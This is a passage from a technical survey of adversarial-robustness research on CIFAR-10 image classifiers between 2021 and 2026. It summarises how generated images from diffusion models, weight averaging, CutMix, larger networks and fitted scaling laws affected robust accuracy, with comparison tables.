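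## Generated data and larger models, 2021 to 2026

Adversarial weight perturbation improves robustness without adding to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but extra images had brought larger gains in most comparisons. The main source of extra images, 80 Million Tiny Images, went offline in 2020. From 2021 on, several groups followed the steps of RST but took the extra images from a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training images.

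*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined generated images with weight averaging and heavier augmentation. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used up to 100 million generated images and examined why they help. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) generated images with a better diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted formulas for how robustness grows with network size and data.

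All four groups trained with the TRADES loss. The table gives their best CIFAR-10 results without extra collected images, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column is clean accuracy minus robustness, which estimates the boundary error.

| Study | Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, augmentation only | 0 | WRN-70-16 | 87.25% | 60.07% | 27.2 |
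| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 24.3 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |

The first three scores also include the MultiTargeted attack, which changed the AutoAttack figure by at most about 0.1 points. For comparison, Rice and colleagues' AT-ES network, a WRN-34-20, scores 53.42%.

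The better generator of 2023 raised robustness by 4.6 points and clean accuracy by 4.5, so the stability of predictions under attack hardly changed. From 2023 to 2024, robustness rose another 3.0 points and clean accuracy only 0.4, so nearly all of that robustness gain came from more stable predictions.

### Weight averaging and augmentation

Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup were no better than early stopping alone. Rebuffi and colleagues found that both help when combined with weight averaging, which keeps a second set of weights θ′ that slowly follows the trained weights θ:

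$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The averaged weights θ′ are updated after every training step and used for testing. With τ = 0.999, the average covers about the last 1,000 steps, or roughly ten epochs at a batch size of 512.

Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints works best when all of them are robust. In ordinary adversarial training, robustness falls after the learning rate is cut, so the average includes more and more overfitted weights and becomes less robust too. An augmentation that keeps robustness steady avoids this, even if its best single checkpoint is worse. With Mixup, for example, the best checkpoint was less robust than with ordinary cropping and flipping, but averaging raised robustness by up to 5.8 points and put Mixup ahead.

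CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, worked best. Robustness did not decline late in training, and averaging added 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 for cutout, which still overfitted. Over ten runs each with a WRN-28-10, mean robustness was 54.4% with cropping and flipping and 57.5% with CutMix. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the conference version of this part of the work, reports a 2.87-point improvement over the best earlier model.

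The benefit of CutMix mostly disappears when there are additional images to train on. With Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 collected images, CutMix lowered the robustness of a WRN-28-10 from 63.1% to 62.1% and raised that of a WRN-70-16 from 65.9% to 66.6%. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues tried five augmentations, including CutMix, and none beat cropping and flipping.

### Generated images in place of collected ones

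Gowal and colleagues followed RST, with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier, but took the extra images from generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They compared several generators, using a WRN-28-10 and a million images from each generator. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from real ones in the internal features of an image classifier, so a lower FID is better.

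| Source of the extra images | FID | Test robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian noise fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7% |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. The Gaussian images are only colored blurs, but they added almost a point, more than twice the baseline runs' standard deviation of 0.39. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also tested DDPM images in adversarial training, with equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch.

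FID does not fully predict the benefit, since StyleGAN2 has the better score but DDPM gives the more robust network. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorizes its training images. Their evidence is that 28.1% of its images had their nearest neighbor in the training set and 27.2% in the test set, while the two shares were almost equal for DDPM. This imbalance is small for explaining a 2.6-point difference in robustness between the two networks.

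They also proved that generated images are sufficient to train a robust network of unlimited capacity if three conditions hold: the labeling classifier is right on every realistic image, the generator never produces images that are adversarial for this classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. The generator's distribution doesn't have to match the real one, which helps explain the result with the colored blurs. A network of limited capacity needs a closer match, because unrealistic images use up part of that capacity.

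In practice, the labels can be fairly inaccurate. The WRN-28-10 still reached 58.2% when the labeling classifier was only 74.5% accurate. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar tolerance for wrong labels with collected images.

These gains qualify what Schmidt and colleagues suggested, that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training. The DDPM was trained only on the same 50,000 images, yet its output raised robustness by 6.3 points, so the original images must have held information that adversarial training alone did not extract. With 100 million DDPM images and longer training, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.4% robust accuracy, about the same as with the 500,000 collected images.

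Elsewhere the benefit varied. DDPM images added 4.1 points on SVHN but only 0.9 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255.

### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), published in 2022, and otherwise kept most of the training procedure of Rebuffi and colleagues. With a million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million DDPM images to match that, and their network was 3.6 points less accurate on clean images.

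EDM runs faster with fewer denoising steps but produces worse images, so varying the number of steps tests how image quality affects robustness. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and 57.8% robustness, ten gave 2.5 and 62.8%, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.4%. Using more than twenty steps improved neither.

Part of the gain comes from the labels. EDM can generate an image of a requested class, so no classifier is needed to label it. When Wang and colleagues generated images without requesting a class and used pseudo-labels as in RST, robustness fell by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.4.

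Their largest run trained a WRN-70-16 with 50 million generated images and produced the first network to exceed 90% clean accuracy and 70% robustness without outside images. The RobustBench leaders at the time had 66.1% robustness without outside images and 66.6% with them. At the reported 9.9 minutes per epoch, the run's 2,000 epochs take almost 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors.

### When robust overfitting disappears

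Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 models with different numbers of generated images but the same number of training steps. Each model trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, 30% original and 70% generated. The second column is calculated from these settings. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-40 robustness on 1,024 validation images. Both scores are test robustness under AutoAttack.

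| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 54.4% | 45.3% | −9.1 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.7% | 48.9% | −6.9 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.9% | 53.4% | −5.4 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.9% | 59.1% | −0.8 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.4% | 63.5% | +0.2 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0.0 |

Robust overfitting was nearly gone at 200,000 images and could not be detected at 500,000. The first row also shows that neither the TRADES loss nor weight averaging prevents this overfitting in a long training run on the original images alone.

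With enough data, longer training helps again, as it usually does in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues varied the number of epochs, using 20 million generated images and a larger batch.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 800 | 53.1% | 44.6% |
| 20 million | 400 | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 66.3% | 66.6% |
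| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Original images made up 20% of each batch in the runs with generated data, so the longest run used each of them about 480 times. The 400-epoch run without generated images used each original image fewer times but lost almost 10 points. Repeating the original images evidently does not cause the decline when most of each batch is new.

Adding many generated images does not always stop robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues added a million images from BigGAN, VDVAE or DDPM, and only the DDPM images stopped it. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 and wide residual networks, and a harder data set may need more images or better ones.

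### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. In nearly all cases the network saw each image once. One of their fitted formulas, with the constants filled in, is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and F is the FID of those images. L is the TRADES loss at β = 5 on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. Neither change reduces the third term, which only better images can lower, to a minimum of 0.48.

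They converted loss L to test robustness with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. This predicts robustness under a PGD-40 attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. For their best network, N is 366 million, D is 500 million (including repeated images) and F is about 1.65. The formula divides the shortfall as follows.

| Part of the loss | Value | Lost robustness (points) |
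|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4 |
| Limited number of images | 0.08 | 6 |
| Imperfect images | 0.08 | 6 |
| Remaining floor | 0.48 | 10 |

The predicted robust accuracy is about 74%, close to the 73.7% measured under AutoAttack. It would approach 90% with unlimited data of perfect quality and a network of unlimited size.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training the best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰.

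According to the formulas, the 2023 WRN-70-16 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a WRN-82-8 with less than a third of the parameters but more training images reached 71.6%, 0.9 points higher than the WRN-70-16.

### Attacked images that people misread

The floor of 10 points may be partly due to the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified and showed them to three members of their research group and to the model GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the correct class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog where the original showed a horse.

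Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robustness from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people classify all the other attacked images correctly, as the study assumes, their average accuracy on the full set is 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. This agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three people, who saw attacks designed to fool the network. Attacks designed to fool people could lower human accuracy further.

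The result also limits what we can conclude from Yang and colleagues' measurement that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are separated by nearly seven times the budget. They measured distances between existing images, but a changed image can look like a dog to people even if no dog in the data set is close to it.

### Where the remaining error lies

After a long training run without extra data, the robust generalization gap accounts for almost all of the robust test error. Wang and colleagues report that the training loss approaches zero and that the gap is nearly 60 points, but the gap can be at most 53.5 points because the last checkpoint had 46.5% test robustness under PGD-40.

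With more generated images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, which narrowed the robust generalization gap. These results are shown in plots, without exact figures. Stutz and colleagues still provide the clearest numbers. In their results for adversarial training (AT) with collected images, the gap accounted for only 5.7 of the 48.9 percentage points of error.

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on DDPM images alone and tested it on both CIFAR-10 and new DDPM images. With a million training images, the reported robustness was 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points higher, or about 64%, on the new DDPM images. Most of the error was therefore present even when the test images came from the same source as the training data. With BigGAN training images, most of the error appeared only when the source changed, as robustness was about 95% on new BigGAN images but only 43.3% on CIFAR-10.

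Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on 300 million generated images, each used once, with no original CIFAR-10 images. It reached 71.7%. Because each batch contains only images the network has never seen, memorization cannot lower its error on them. The error on those batches is therefore a failure to fit the generated data, and the rest of the test error comes from differences between generated and real images.

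The evidence is mixed on whether a larger network helps more when there is more data, as it should if poor fit is the main problem. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 added 2.7 points without extra data, 2.9 with a million DDPM images and 2.7 with 100 million. However, Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks with few parameters underfitted large, high-quality data sets, and they left those runs out when fitting their formula.

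The shortfall in test robustness therefore now comes mostly from low training robustness rather than from the generalization gap, at least on CIFAR-10. The size of the remaining gap for the best networks is unknown without their training robustness under AutoAttack.

### Whether the loss still matters

Early stopping matters least at this scale. When the best and last checkpoints are equally robust, AT-ES and AT are practically the same method, and a validation set mainly protects against a chance drop in robustness in the final epoch.

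There is less evidence on TRADES and MART because all four groups used TRADES and did not compare it with AT or MART on their largest data sets. The closest comparison is from 2020, by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, using 500,000 collected images. TRADES was about a point ahead of AT, and MART was slightly behind AT. By contrast, generated data and longer training raised the test robustness of a WRN-28-10 trained with the TRADES loss from about 54% to 67%.

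Changing the weight of the stability penalty also had less effect than before. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues obtained these results for a WRN-28-10:

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 63.2% |

Raising β from 2 to 5 increased robustness by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. In the original TRADES experiments on a ResNet-18, the same change increased robustness by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. The networks and attacks differ, so only the direction is informative. A flat response to β also doesn't show that adversarial training (AT) would do as well as TRADES, because AT is not TRADES with a low β.

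*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares AT and TRADES in robust fine-tuning, where adversarial training starts from a network already trained on other images. This setting uses much more data than CIFAR-10. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. TRADES helped most in convolutional networks and in hybrids of convolution and attention. In purely attention-based networks, such as vision transformers, the two losses did equally well. The comparison uses average rankings, so it does not give the advantage in points of robustness. TRADES also needs more memory, because training has to store the network's computations for both the clean and the attacked image. This is a practical reason to prefer AT for very large networks.

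MART has no comparable test at this scale. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still cites MART alongside TRADES as a standard change to the training objective. It attributes other improvements in robustness to tuned settings, weight perturbation and strong augmentation.
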